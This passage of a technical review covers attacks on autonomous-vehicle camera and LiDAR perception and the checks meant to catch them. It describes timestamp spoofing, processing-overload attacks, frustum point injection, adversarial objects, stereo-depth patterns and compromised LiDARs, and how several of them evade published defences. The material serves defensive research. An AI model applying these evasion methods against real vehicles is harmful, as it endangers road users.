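The tracker depended more on the camera. Its accuracy fell 73%, from 82.1 to 22.1, when the camera was three frames late. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023), an earlier study without an attacker, found that LiDAR delays harmed tracking more than camera delays, which reduced its robustness score by only 10–20%. Which sensor's timing matters more seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

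When the camera and LiDAR data were both five frames late, the tracker still scored 80.9. The images and LiDAR points matched, so a check that compares them could also miss the delay. But the vehicle would be reacting to a scene half a second old, and at 30 m/s it would have travelled 15 m in that time. When both sensors had random delays of up to five frames, the images and points no longer matched, and tracking accuracy fell by 60.5%.

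### From false timestamps to a collision

To test the attack on real network hardware, the team connected four Raspberry Pi computers by automotive Ethernet. Two replayed KITTI images and scans, and a third paired the data. The fourth, the attacker's computer, took over as the master clock and repeatedly set the time back by 0.2 seconds. The pairing software then accepted images and scans from different moments because their timestamps still differed by less than the software's 0.1-second tolerance.

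In a driving simulator, the attacker posed as the three LiDARs of a vehicle running Autoware. Just before each real scan was due, the attacker sent an old one with a new timestamp. In one run, the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a car that had already passed. The outdated scans also disturbed the vehicle's estimate of its own position, and it drove into a kerb.

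The team hasn't tried DejaVu on a physical vehicle, where varying network delays would make precise timing harder. The recordings also had low frame rates, so a one-frame delay lasted longer than it would on a faster sensor.

Shahriar and colleagues argue that PhyScout would miss small timestamp changes because they cause no obvious spatial conflict, though they report no test of this. Comparing LiDAR points directly with image pixels might work better. Suppose a vehicle at 50 km/h receives a scan that is 0.1 seconds old but has a current timestamp. A road sign 15 m ahead and 3 m to the side appears 1.4 m too far away in the point cloud. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that puts its points about 17 pixels from the sign in the image. Similar shifts across many stationary objects would suggest a timing error. When the vehicle is stopped, only moving objects would reveal the delay.

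Ordinary timing errors complicate such a test, because one timestamp for a whole scan is only approximate. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset of recorded drives, compares ways to match LiDAR objects with camera images. Matching by scan timestamp gave an average overlap of 37%. Using the average time of each object's own points raised this to 46% and reduced the average distance between the objects' centres from 62 to 50 pixels. A stage that keeps only one timestamp per scan would therefore need a wide tolerance, which would also hide small malicious delays.

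### Defences against false timing

Shahriar and colleagues propose signed timestamps from a hardware clock and increasing sequence numbers. These would expose impostors and repeated scans. However, a sensor whose clock is wrong will still sign the wrong time, and an attacker who controls the sensor's computer may be able to use its key. They therefore also suggest comparing several sources of time, such as the network clock, satellite time and a local clock in each device. They acknowledge that these measures add overhead.

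They also built a detector that looks at the content of the data. A neural network converts images and point clouds into a common numerical form so that they can be compared. The detector takes three consecutive pairs and compares every image with every point cloud, which gives a 3 × 3 grid of similarities. A one-class support vector machine, a method that learns the range of normal examples, then flags unusual grids. The team trained it on half of the attack-free test data and tested it on the other half after adding attacks.

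The reported metric is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a random attacked sample as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Attack | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant delay | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random delay | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Random delays are harder to detect because some pairs still match by chance. With an AUC of 0.88, the detector rates normal data as more suspicious than attacked data in about one in eight comparisons, so a threshold low enough to catch most attacks could also raise many false alarms. At 10 Hz, the detector also needs 200 ms from the first false pair to fill its window of three. The team warns that it may not work as well in unfamiliar driving conditions or against adaptive attacks.

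A driving model can also learn to tolerate late data. *Timealign* (2024) describes a model that predicts the current LiDAR data and combines this prediction with the data that arrived. It uses the camera image to determine which of the two better matches the current scene. This may help with ordinary delays, but it makes the LiDAR input depend on the camera, so a false image could corrupt both inputs.

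### Attacks that overload the processing

An attacker can also delay a check by giving it too much work. *SlowLiDAR* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attack on LiDAR object detectors, in which an optimisation program searches for small changes to the points that increase the detector's running time. Some processing steps are not differentiable, so the search uses smooth approximations of them. The attack significantly slowed six popular LiDAR detection systems. However, the team altered the point clouds digitally, and a roadside laser would have to reproduce those small changes on a moving vehicle.

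Another attack, CP-FREEZER, targets vehicles that share sensor data by radio. Gu and colleagues report that its false messages increased processing time more than 90-fold, to over 3 seconds per frame, and that the attack succeeded every time on a vehicle testbed. A checking stage that accepts data only from the vehicle's own sensors isn't exposed to this attack.

*SlowTrack* (2023) targets cameras in a similar way, by creating many false objects that the tracker has to match with earlier ones. With M tracked objects and N new detections, the software may have to compare M × N pairs. Gu and colleagues report that the attack made the tracking step 454 times slower on average, but the whole camera pipeline only 28 times slower. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer designed for robots and vehicles, tracking time rose about 43-fold, from 3.3 to 140 ms. Simulated vehicles crashed in about 95% of attacks.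 *SlowTrack* leaves open whether the attack would work outside a simulation. *SlowPerception* (2024) physically tested a version that uses a projector and, according to Gu and colleagues, caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds.

Other evidence suggests some of these attacks are less practical than they look. Gu and colleagues describe an independent evaluation of four attacks that flood a camera detector with candidate boxes. The attacks didn't transfer between detector versions, and the evaluators concluded that they couldn't produce enough boxes to exceed a budget of 100–500 ms when a graphics processor filtered them. That conclusion came partly from calculation and covered one family of detectors, so it doesn't rule out attacks on LiDAR processing or on the checks themselves.

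A checking stage could be overloaded if its work grows with the number of objects. If false points led a detector to report 30 unclear cars, CARLO would need about 3 seconds to test them one at a time. The stage therefore has to limit how many objects enter the slow test, since limiting the results afterwards wouldn't save any time. It also has to limit stored objects, because a tracker that adds up to 300 new detections per image and keeps them for 30 images could accumulate 9,000.

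An attacker could also exploit a limit on the number of objects checked by adding enough false ones to fill it, leaving a real car unchecked. The checking stage can reduce this risk by testing the closest objects in the vehicle's path first and marking any objects over the limit as unchecked.

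## How often will the checks raise false alarms, and what should an alarm trigger?

A LiDAR that scans 10 times a second produces 36,000 scans an hour. If a check wrongly flags 1 correct scan in 10,000, it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, about one every 17 minutes. Passengers wouldn't accept a vehicle that braked hard each time, so the response has to depend on how likely an alarm is to be true.

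### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose attackers target one driving hour in a million, and the checks raise only one false alarm per 100 hours. There would then be about 10,000 false alarms for every attack. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each drive 10 hours a day would have 300 false alarms a day, but an attack only about once every 33 days.

Even 0.01 false alarms an hour is a demanding target because it allows only one wrongly flagged scan in 3.6 million. Better detection would barely change the ratio of true to false alarms. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% adds one true alarm in 10 million hours, while halving the false alarm rate removes 50,000 false ones over the same period. Sensor faults are probably more common than attacks, so counting them may raise the share of alarms that point to a real problem.

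### Waiting for repeated alarms

ADoPT, a check that follows LiDAR points from scan to scan, wrongly flags 4.5% of correct scans at one of its settings, which is 1,620 false alarms an hour at 10 Hz. If false alarms in successive scans were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce a rate of p to p³, leaving about three false alarms an hour.

The rule also makes attacks harder to catch. A check that flags 90% of attacked scans flags the first three in a row only 73% of the time. Requiring three alarms in five scans raises the chance of detection to 99%, but at ADoPT's false alarm rate, about 31 five-scan groups would meet that condition by chance every hour.

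Real errors often persist, which weakens the benefit of waiting. A shop window can produce a false copy of a car in scan after scan. Rain can last for hours, and a camera that has slipped in its mount disagrees with the LiDAR for the rest of the journey. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1 scan in 10,000, but each false alarm has a 50% chance of recurring in the next scan. The rate of three in a row is then

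0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 36,000 = 0.9 an hour

With independent errors, it would happen about once in 3,000 years of continuous driving.

*Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) contains a small example of such clustering. Its check for false GPS positions has a chosen false alarm rate of 0.001 per measurement. Over 180 measurements, taken once a second, the chance of at least one false alarm should be

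1 − (1 − 0.001)^180 = 16.5%

In 100 simulated runs without an attack, the check raised 15 false alarms, close to the expected 18. These alarms fell in only 9 runs, while 15 independent alarms would have fallen in about 14 runs.

Waiting helps more if the vehicle's view changes in the meantime. A reflection in a window may disappear as the vehicle passes, while a real parked car stays where it is. A calibration error persists, so the stage should treat a long series of similar flags as one continuing problem.

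### What a test without false alarms proves

Suppose a check raises no false alarms in 60 independent trials. If its true false alarm rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^60. That chance is 5% when p is 4.9%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 4.9%. For n trials with no false alarms, this upper limit is about 3 / n.

The same approximation works for hours of driving. To show that a stage raises fewer than 0.01 false alarms an hour, engineers would need about 300 hours without one, or 15,000 km at 50 km/h. Those hours would also have to include the weather and roads the vehicle will meet in service.

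The published tests are much smaller. For comparison, the last column converts their rates to alarms an hour at 10 scans a second:

| Check | Correct data wrongly flagged | Test data | False alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47–48% of scans | nuScenes | About 17,000 |
| 3D-TC2 | 16–21% of scans | nuScenes | 5,900–7,500 |
| ADoPT | 4.5% or 9.3% of scans, depending on settings | nuScenes | 1,600 or 3,300 |
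| Shadow-Catcher | 6.9% of objects | 600 KITTI scenes | About 18,000 with 10 objects per scan |
| Zhang's depth maps | 1%, chosen in advance | 1,000 KITTI samples | 360 |
| LD3 | None in 98 segments | One 25 km night drive | Too few data |

KITTI contains daytime drives in mostly dry weather, while nuScenes includes some rain and night driving. The longest single drive in the table is LD3's 25 km, which takes half an hour at 50 km/h.

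The first three rows come from the comparison by Cho and colleagues. Its test with dense false objects used 10 nuScenes recordings of 20 seconds each, just over three minutes of driving. A second test, with sparse false cars of at most 64 points, used 150 recordings. ADoPT ignored clusters of fewer than 17 points in the dense test, but had to accept clusters as small as 9 points in the sparse one, which raised its false alarm rate from 4.5% to 9.3%. Because the type of attack can't be known in advance, a vehicle would need the more sensitive settings or both sets at once.

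The team chose the settings that came closest to 100% detection with no false alarms. This method gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of missed attacks. A setting with 90% detection and 0.1% false alarms would have scored worse than the chosen one, even though it would produce 36 false alarms an hour instead of 1,620. Because attacks are so rare, the setting with fewer false alarms would be better for a vehicle.

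Speed is also an obstacle. The estimate of 0.1 seconds per movement was an example in the team's calculation. The complete method took 2.1 seconds on their server, or 0.7 seconds with a coarser point cloud that kept about 87% of the detection accuracy.

You and colleagues ranked 3D-TC2 above CARLO and Shadow-Catcher by detection rate, which hides its many false alarms.

In five of the seven attack cases Zhang tested with three sensors, the method detected every attack at every false alarm rate tried. In the other two, it detected over 99.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 5%. In most cases, the threshold could therefore be set to raise far fewer false alarms, but 1,000 samples are too few to confirm a false alarm rate below about 0.3%.

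Engineers can also set a threshold at the largest error recorded in normal driving. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) does this for the difference between GPS data and the vehicle's own sensors. The threshold then causes no false alarms on the recordings used to set it, but may still cause them on new ones. If engineers take the largest error from five similar drives, a sixth has a one-in-six chance of exceeding it. One unusually large error can also raise the threshold so far that a small attack goes undetected.

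### Combining several checks

Suppose a check flags 90% of attacked scans and 1% of correct ones. Each flag then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. If the chance of an attack is one in a million beforehand, the result depends on how many independent checks of this quality raise a flag:

| Checks that raise a flag | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 2 | About 1 in 120 |
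| 3 | About 42% |

The false alarm rate also depends on how the stage combines its checks. If it raises an alarm when either of two checks does, it catches 99% of attacks but flags 2% of correct scans. If it requires both, it catches 81% of attacks and flags only 0.01% of correct scans. A sensible compromise is to record an alarm from either check but require both before any strong response.

These figures assume that the checks fail for unrelated reasons. Fog can empty part of a point cloud, blur the image and hide a mapped wall, so three flags in fog may be little more informative than one. Developers therefore have to measure how often the checks fail together in the same conditions.

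Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, tested a second check of this kind on drones and small ground robots. Their system, DeLorean, starts when an existing detector raises an alarm. It looks at how much each measured quantity, such as position or rotation speed, has changed across four successive time steps. It blames a sensor only if both changes it calculates from those steps exceed

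δ = median + 3 × standard deviation

where both statistics come from normal missions. This filters out many brief disturbances.

To provoke false alarms, the team simulated a drone in a 15 km/h wind without any attack. Three simpler diagnosis methods wrongly flagged a sensor in 15–20% of missions, compared with 5% for DeLorean. With 20 missions per method, these rates amount to three or four false alarms versus one, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Unnecessary recovery delayed missions by over 10% on average with the simpler methods and by about 1% with DeLorean.

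### Which sensor is wrong?

When two sensors conflict, a third can show which one is wrong, as in Zhang's method. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applies the same principle to a network of tests.

For tests that compare two components at a time, a theorem they adapt from research on multiprocessor computers sets a limit. To guarantee correct identification, the number of faults can't exceed

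(N − 1) / 2

where N is the number of components that could be faulty. Two components allow no guaranteed identification, three allow one fault, and five allow two. Each component must also take part in at least as many tests as there are faults to identify.

The number of simultaneous faults the system is guaranteed to identify depends heavily on how reliable its tests are. Antonante and colleagues applied 18 tests to the object lists from Apollo's camera, LiDAR, radar and fusion software. If every test were perfect, the system could identify any five simultaneous faults. If a test could give the wrong answer when everything it compared was faulty, the number fell to three. If a test could miss any fault, there was no guarantee.

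In practice, the software has to find the most probable explanation for the failed tests. The team used a factor graph for this, a model that links each possible fault to the tests it should cause to fail. In simulated driving scenes, it correctly judged whether each possible fault was present 93.3% of the time. A much simpler rule, which always blamed the sensor ranked lower in a fixed order of reliability, reached 92.4% but raised more false alarms. The fixed order is also dangerous under attack because it ranked the LiDAR above the camera. If an attacker used a laser to inject a false car into the LiDAR data, the software would blame the camera.

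The best method's precision, the share of reported faults that were real, rose from about 90% to 97% when it used two successive rounds of tests instead of one. However, the scenes were designed to provoke faults, so the same software's precision would be lower on ordinary roads, where faults are rarer.

In a further simulation, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The vehicle was travelling at 8.4 m/s and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. When the deer moved from the radar's field of view into the LiDAR's, the LiDAR software missed it too. The camera and LiDAR then agreed, so the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. A stage should therefore keep an alarm active until it has positive evidence that the road is clear. The monitor raised no false alarms in 10 runs of this scene, but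 with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

Moving the vehicle may also help identify the cause of an alarm. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that different faults can trigger the same test. Its software predicts the test results for each possible fault and chooses movements that should make those results differ, while staying close to the planned path. In a simulation, a space robot turned its camera to distinguish sensor damage from poor viewing conditions. The method assumes only one fault at a time. A car has less freedom to move, but it can use the turns it makes anyway. During a turn, lens damage stays in the same part of the image, while a dark wall moves across it.

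### The harm of braking for nothing

US safety investigations provide evidence that needless braking is dangerous in traffic, though they concern automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars rather than plausibility checks. In February 2022, NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation into 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints of unexpected braking, and warned that the sudden deceleration increases the risk of a collision.

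By April 2024, the investigation covered around 3 million vehicles. Carrier Management (2024) reports 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to the problem. A separate NHTSA investigation of 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports lists 106 complaints, 412 manufacturer reports, three crashes or fires, and eight injuries.

These numbers can't be used to calculate the risk of a crash each time a car brakes needlessly, because many drivers never report a harmless incident and some reports may have other causes. Even a small risk would matter. If a stage braked hard for all 10,000 false alarms in a million hours, and only one stop in 1,000 caused a crash, it would cause 10 crashes for every attack.

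### Matching the response to the alarm

A stage needs several responses because alarms differ in how certain and how urgent they are:

| Response | When it fits | Cost if the data were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Log the conflict | It lies far from the vehicle's path, or only one weak check has raised a flag | Storage and engineers' time |
| Lower trust in one sensor | Several tests blame the same sensor | Less accurate perception |
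| Withhold a region and mark it unknown | The data there are physically impossible | The vehicle loses detail about a real object |
| Slow down | The conflict is in the vehicle's path, and there is time for more scans | A short delay and some risk from behind |
| Move to a minimal risk condition | Too little trustworthy sensor data remains | A blocked lane and a risk of being hit |

When two sensors contradict each other, the driving model should keep both measurements as possibilities and choose a path that is safe for either. It shouldn't average them, even if an alarm has lowered its trust in one sensor. If the LiDAR puts a car at 15 m and the camera software puts it at 40 m, the average is 27.5 m, where neither detected a car.

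*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that no response is safe in every situation, and that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. For a car, stopping in a motorway lane may be more dangerous than driving slowly to the hard shoulder, if enough sensors still work for it to get there.

### Why deleting a suspected car is worse than slowing for it

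Deleting a real car from the data can cause a collision, while slowing for a false one usually causes only a delay. Let q be the probability that a suspected car is real. Deleting it has the lower expected cost only if

q × cost of a collision < (1 − q) × cost of needless braking

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad, q must be below about 0.1%. An alarm that is right 99% of the time gives a q of 1%, which is ten times too high. With 10,000 false alarms for every attack, a stage that deleted flagged objects would mostly delete real ones.

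The vehicle can respond more gently when the suspected car is farther away. At 50 km/h with the car 60 m ahead, it can brake at 2 m/s² for one second, which slows it to about 43 km/h and gives the LiDAR time for 10 more scans. The car is then still 47 m away, and an emergency stop at 7.5 m/s² would take only 9.4 m. If the suspected car is only 15 m ahead, the vehicle has to brake hard at once. The checking stage could prevent that stop only if it already had very strong evidence that the car was not real.

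*Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) tested what happens when software wrongly treats a real vehicle as a false one. In simulations of an intersection, the other vehicles could still use cameras and object detection to avoid it. With a detection accuracy of 85–95%, between 0.04% and 5% of the runs ended in a collision.

### Driving on without the suspect sensor

After an alarm, a vehicle may have to continue for a few seconds without data it normally uses. DeLorean shows the advantage of removing only the sensors under suspicion. It works in four steps:

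1. During normal operation, it stores the vehicle's estimated position, speed and other states in successive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds.
2. When the detector raises an alarm, it discards the current window, which may contain false data, and goes back to the previous one.
3. It identifies the false sensors and replaces only their measurements with predictions from the stored states and a model of the vehicle's motion.
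4. It combines these predictions with live data from the other sensors and passes the result to a recovery controller.

In simulated missions where an attack affected one sensor, DeLorean completed every mission and took 2.4% longer than normal, while a method that ignores every sensor after any alarm completed 90% and took 14.5% longer. When attacks affected all five types of sensor, DeLorean had no live data left to use either, so both methods completed 82% of missions and crashed in 4%. In one demonstration, the method that ignores every sensor sent a drone up to 18 m instead of 10 m because it could not detect that the drone had reached its target height.

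The team counted a mission as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 m of its destination, which is far too loose for a car in a lane. The sensors measured the vehicle's position and motion, not surrounding objects, and the team assumed there were no obstacles. A car can use past data to predict its own position for a few seconds, but not the position of a pedestrian its sensors have never detected.

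*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) adds rules for safe movement, such as staying 5 m from obstacles and within a set boundary. A neural network learns to control the vehicle by trial and error in simulation. Its reward depends on how well it follows each rule, so it can correct its path before breaking one. In the version the team preferred, the network takes over only after an alarm.

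They triggered this version with deliberate false alarms in 500 simulated drone missions, and it broke no rules. A baseline trained with a simpler reward, which recorded only whether each rule was kept or broken, had a violation rate of about 25%. Testing with false alarms is valuable for any response, since most activations on real roads would probably come from them.

Under obvious attacks on one sensor, SpecGuard got to within 5 m of its destination in 92% of missions, compared with at most 46% for five earlier methods. It had no collisions, even when it missed the destination. When the team attacked GPS and the gyroscope together, the rate of rule violations rose from 13.5% to 24%. The team also tested a real drone and a real rover, though they added the false data in software. The drone recovered in 18 of 20 missions and the rover in all 20, with no crashes.

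SpecGuard's tests exclude LiDAR spoofing and images projected into a camera. Its obstacle rules only work if the vehicle can still measure where the obstacles are, so a car with false LiDAR data would need reliable data from another sensor to follow those rules.

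## How can attackers evade the checks or turn them against the vehicle?

Many published tests use attacks that aren't designed to get past the checks. For example, the attacker injects a false car on an empty road, but the camera image shows nothing there. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and makes the false data agree with the data the check compares it with. An attacker may also try to set off the check deliberately, so that the vehicle brakes for nothing or discards data about a real car.

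### False points in line with a real car

A single camera can't measure how far away a car is, so LiDAR points at many distances can match the same car in the image. The frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues places false points in line with a real car, in front of or behind it. The researchers assumed an attacker who could inject up to 200 points and knew roughly where the car was, but couldn't alter the camera image and knew nothing about the driving software.

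False LiDAR points can make a second car appear, hide the real one or make it appear in the wrong place. In one example, a real car 25 m away returned 238 LiDAR points. Adding 20 false points 7 m behind it was enough to make a camera–LiDAR model report the car at the false position. A random cluster of points worked about as well as one shaped like a car.

The team simulated over 75 million attacks on KITTI recordings. They tested three LiDAR-only detectors and four that also use camera images, and varied the number of false points and their distance from the real car. When the real car was 15–40 m away, at least one combination of number and distance created a false object in nearly every case. Fewer than 20 points, on average, were enough to deceive nearly all the detectors. For every detector but one, about half of the real cars 35 m away could be hidden by at least one combination.

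These figures assume that the attacker finds the best combination for each scene. On a road, an attacker can't try thousands of combinations on the same car, so the success rate would be lower.

### How the defences performed

The team tested three defences, each with nearly 25,000 frustum attacks. CARLO looks for laser pulses that pass through a supposedly solid car, and Shadow-Catcher looks for echoes in the empty region behind it. SVF (sequential view fusion) is a change to the object detector that adds information from the LiDAR's front view. The table compares the results with those for simple attacks at close range:

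| Defence | Simple attacks, 5–8 m ahead | Frustum attacks that still succeeded | Real objects wrongly rejected in the frustum tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Success rate cut to about 5.5% | 92–100% | Not reported |
| SVF | Success rate greatly reduced | 90% | Not reported |
| Shadow-Catcher | 94% of false objects detected, 6.9% of real ones flagged | 58–91% | 64–97% |

CARLO failed because all the false points in these tests lay 5–16 m behind a real car. The real car blocked most of the pulses, so few echoes came from beyond the false car. A false car in front of a real one is more likely to cause hard braking, but the tests did not include this case. CARLO might do better in that case, because echoes from the real car would appear behind the false one.

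The team reimplemented the defences because no source code was available. Its versions of CARLO and SVF matched the original results against simple attacks, so errors in the reimplementation are unlikely to explain the failures.

A reimplementation of Shadow-Catcher did worse than the original, even against simple attacks, and the reason is unclear. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that the original test was unrealistic because Hau and colleagues used the dataset's labels as bounding boxes and tuned the method on the test data. But the reimplementation also rejected real objects more often than false ones, which is worse than guessing. The false points may have contributed by landing in the real cars' shadows. The reimplementation may also have been less accurate than the original.

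The team assessed LIFE by reasoning about its design, without running it. LIFE makes three checks on camera and LiDAR data. Two compare the sensors in the image plane, where the frustum attack keeps them consistent. The third checks only a small set of distinctive points, so it may miss the false cluster. LIFE's developers acknowledge that it can't detect false objects when most of the injected points are behind or very near real objects.

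Even simple attacks got past CARLO at longer range. With a false car 30 m ahead, they succeeded about as often as they did without the defence. A distant car covers a smaller angle and receives fewer LiDAR pulses, so real and false cars look more alike.

The LiDAR and the attacker's laser were stationary in the physical tests, although the target car moved in some of them. Sato and colleagues have since injected points into a LiDAR moving at 60 km/h, but they did not test the frustum attack. Hallyburton and colleagues examined the effect on driving by altering data recorded from a simulator and feeding it to Baidu Apollo, which issued an emergency braking command for a false object. They then replayed Apollo's commands in the simulator.

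### A false object in both sensors

The frustum attack needs a real car for the camera to detect. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes faking the object in both sensors. One device would project an infrared pattern that the camera software mistakes for a car or pedestrian, while another would inject matching LiDAR points. The attacker would have to estimate the vehicle's calibration and keep both signals aligned in space and time as the vehicle moved.

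They simulated the result instead of building the equipment. They pasted objects into images from 400 KITTI scenes and added matching points 20–40 m ahead. An attack succeeded if the detector reported the right kind of object in the intended place with a confidence above 0.5:

| False object | Scenes | Successes | Rate | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 | 88% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 | 83% | 0.56 |
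| Both | 400 | 342 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

It's unclear how much the camera contributed to these results, and the LiDAR points alone might have produced much the same ones. The detector, PointPillars, normally uses only LiDAR points. Khan and Hasan describe a version that combines them with image data, but they report no comparison in which only one sensor's data was false.

The experiment also included no plausibility check. A direct comparison of the image and the LiDAR points would probably show that they are consistent, but other checks might detect the attack. Khan and Hasan define the attacked point cloud as all the real points plus the false ones, so it still contains echoes from behind the false object. CARLO or Shadow-Catcher might detect those echoes, though a real LiDAR that keeps one echo per direction would lose some of them. Stereo cameras might also help, since they should measure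 a flat patch of light instead of an upright pedestrian if the pattern is on the road surface.

### Real objects that perception misses

Attackers can hide an object from both camera and LiDAR detection by changing its shape, without sending false signals to the sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used an optimisation program that starts with an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and changes its surface until a model that combines camera and LiDAR data no longer detects it. The altered cone can look slightly worn or broken.

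The MSF-ADV attack uses objects altered to escape detection, and assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the targeted model. It succeeded more than 91% of the time in tests with three types of object, each in 100 KITTI scenes. Objects designed for one model still worked against another about 75% of the time. With a real LiDAR on a vehicle, the detector missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 scans. In a miniature test with both camera and LiDAR, the object escaped detection at 85–90% of 20 positions. A simulated vehicle running Apollo hit an altered cone in all 100 runs but never hit a normal one.

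In these tests, the sensor data are correct. The echoes and pixels come from the same real object, so a check that compares them would find no conflict. A pre-validation stage could help only if it also detects obstacles independently. Depth Clustering, the geometric detector in Perception Simplex, can detect an object on the road without recognising it as a cone. The method by Hau and Demetriou could search for the cone's shadow in the point cloud, but that shadow would be narrow, with few laser pulses to mark its edges.

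### Patterns that distort stereo depth

Attackers can also fool stereo cameras, which are an obvious defense against the frustum attack because they measure distance. Repeating patterns, such as stripes, can make the software match the wrong pixels. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusion of Depth* that attackers can use such patterns to control the measured distance of a real obstacle. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns could make obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer.

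The attack also worked on PSMNet, the neural network that Zhang uses to compare stereo depth with LiDAR. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.5 m apart, a pattern that makes a car 30 m away appear at 18 m raises the car's disparity from 16.7 to 27.8 pixels. The difference of 11.1 pixels is well above Zhang's limit of 3, so the affected pixels would count as inconsistent. But the car is too small to push the score for the whole image over its threshold. An attacker might also combine a pattern with false LiDAR points so that the stereo and LiDAR distances agree.

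In a driving test, researchers triggered emergency braking in a popular driving system by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle for half a second, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In simulation, the attack worked at up to 40 km/h. A striped fence may accidentally cause the same error.

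Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed one that uses the similarity scores from stereo matching. If several matches score almost equally well, the distance is ambiguous. A checking stage could then mark the stereo measurement as unavailable in that part of the image instead of reporting a conflict with the LiDAR.

### A compromised LiDAR

An attacker can also falsify the data inside the sensor. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who has altered a LiDAR through its supply chain, a software update or remote access. A hidden modification of this kind is called a Trojan and may stay inactive until a chosen moment.

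A LiDAR sends its data in packets with a fixed layout. The receiver can check that the number of points is plausible, that the packets arrive on time, and that the distances are in the right order when the LiDAR reports two echoes in the same direction. An attacker can pass all these checks by changing only the measured distances and leaving the packet structure and laser angles alone.

The team tested two defences that compare tracked objects after perception. One keeps a separate score L for each object and sensor. The score rises when a measurement fits the object, and changes by

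ΔL = log(1 − P)

when the sensor fails to detect it, where P is the expected detection probability. If P is 0.9, each miss lowers the score by 2.3. Suppose the LiDAR detects a false car three times and gains 1 point each time, while the camera misses it three times. Their scores are then 3 and −6.9. The monitor rejects the object if the difference of 9.9 exceeds a threshold.

The other defence also estimates distances from single camera images. It tracks objects separately in the camera and LiDAR data, then matches the tracks in three dimensions.

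The table gives the share of recorded scenes in which false data made the software perceive more danger than before. The first number is for 36 KITTI scenes and the second for 135 nuScenes scenes.

| False LiDAR data | LiDAR only | Camera–LiDAR fusion | Fusion with score monitor | Matching of separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 97% / 100% | 56% / 36% | 25% / 22% | 3% / 2% |
| Old scans in reverse order | 36% / 32% | 44% / 23% | 17% / 14% | 14% / 2% |
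| Real object moved along the line of sight | 65% / 67% | 60% / 57% | 35% / 41% | 0% / 1% |

Even a rough distance estimate from the camera greatly weakened the frustum-style attack in the last row. The score monitor helped less because the camera still detected a car in the right direction. The paper's introduction says that track matching reduced the rate to under 5% for every attack, but its detailed results give 14% for reversed scans in KITTI.

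Both defences also made it easier for an attacker to hide real objects. When an attack deleted a real object from the LiDAR data, ordinary fusion could often keep tracking it with the camera. Both defences treat an object that only one sensor detects as false, so they discarded the camera's correct detection. In KITTI, the attack caused 0.06 additional missed objects per frame with ordinary fusion, compared with 0.42 with the score monitor and 0.43 with track matching. The table doesn't show this effect because it counts only cases where the software perceived a safe scene as unsafe.

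In a simulator, a false object made Apollo brake hard, and scans replayed in reverse order made it hit a stopped car, even though Apollo was using both camera and LiDAR data. The attacks on recorded objects are less certain to work inside a real sensor. For some of them, the malware had to run its own object detector, which may need more computing power than the LiDAR has.

### Setting off the checks on purpose

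An attacker who wants to evade a check usually needs false data that fit several measurements at once, but one convincing conflict is enough to cause an alarm. The attacker could create that conflict by injecting LiDAR points on an empty road, shining light into a camera or using a striped pattern to distort stereo depth. If the vehicle stops for every alarm, any of these attacks could stop it.

False alarms about real objects are more dangerous, because the vehicle may discard the data. Hallyburton and colleagues added up to 200 random false points behind real cars so that laser pulses appeared to pass through the cars. The CARLO check then rejected more than 40% of the cars at 50 m. The attack works better at long range because real cars return few points there, with an average of only 36 at 45–50 m in the KITTI dataset.

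The classifier in Hau and colleagues' Shadow-Catcher can resist such attacks when they use fewer than 200 false points, even if the attacker knows how the classifier works. However, later laser attacks have injected thousands of points.

A vehicle that slows for a suspect object instead of deleting it limits the harm, but an attacker can still use false objects to slow traffic. If many vehicles report similar alarms at one spot, the operator can investigate whether the cause is an attacker or something harmless, such as a striped fence.

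### Calibration, thresholds and packets

An attacker who gains access to the stage's stored settings could raise a threshold so that a false car passes the check. This is hard to notice during normal driving because it causes fewer alarms.

Changing the calibration is usually easier to notice because many correct LiDAR points no longer match the image. An attacker could use this to trigger many alarms. Keeping the calibration secret offers limited protection, since Khan and Hasan cite research suggesting that outsiders can infer such values by observing a vehicle.

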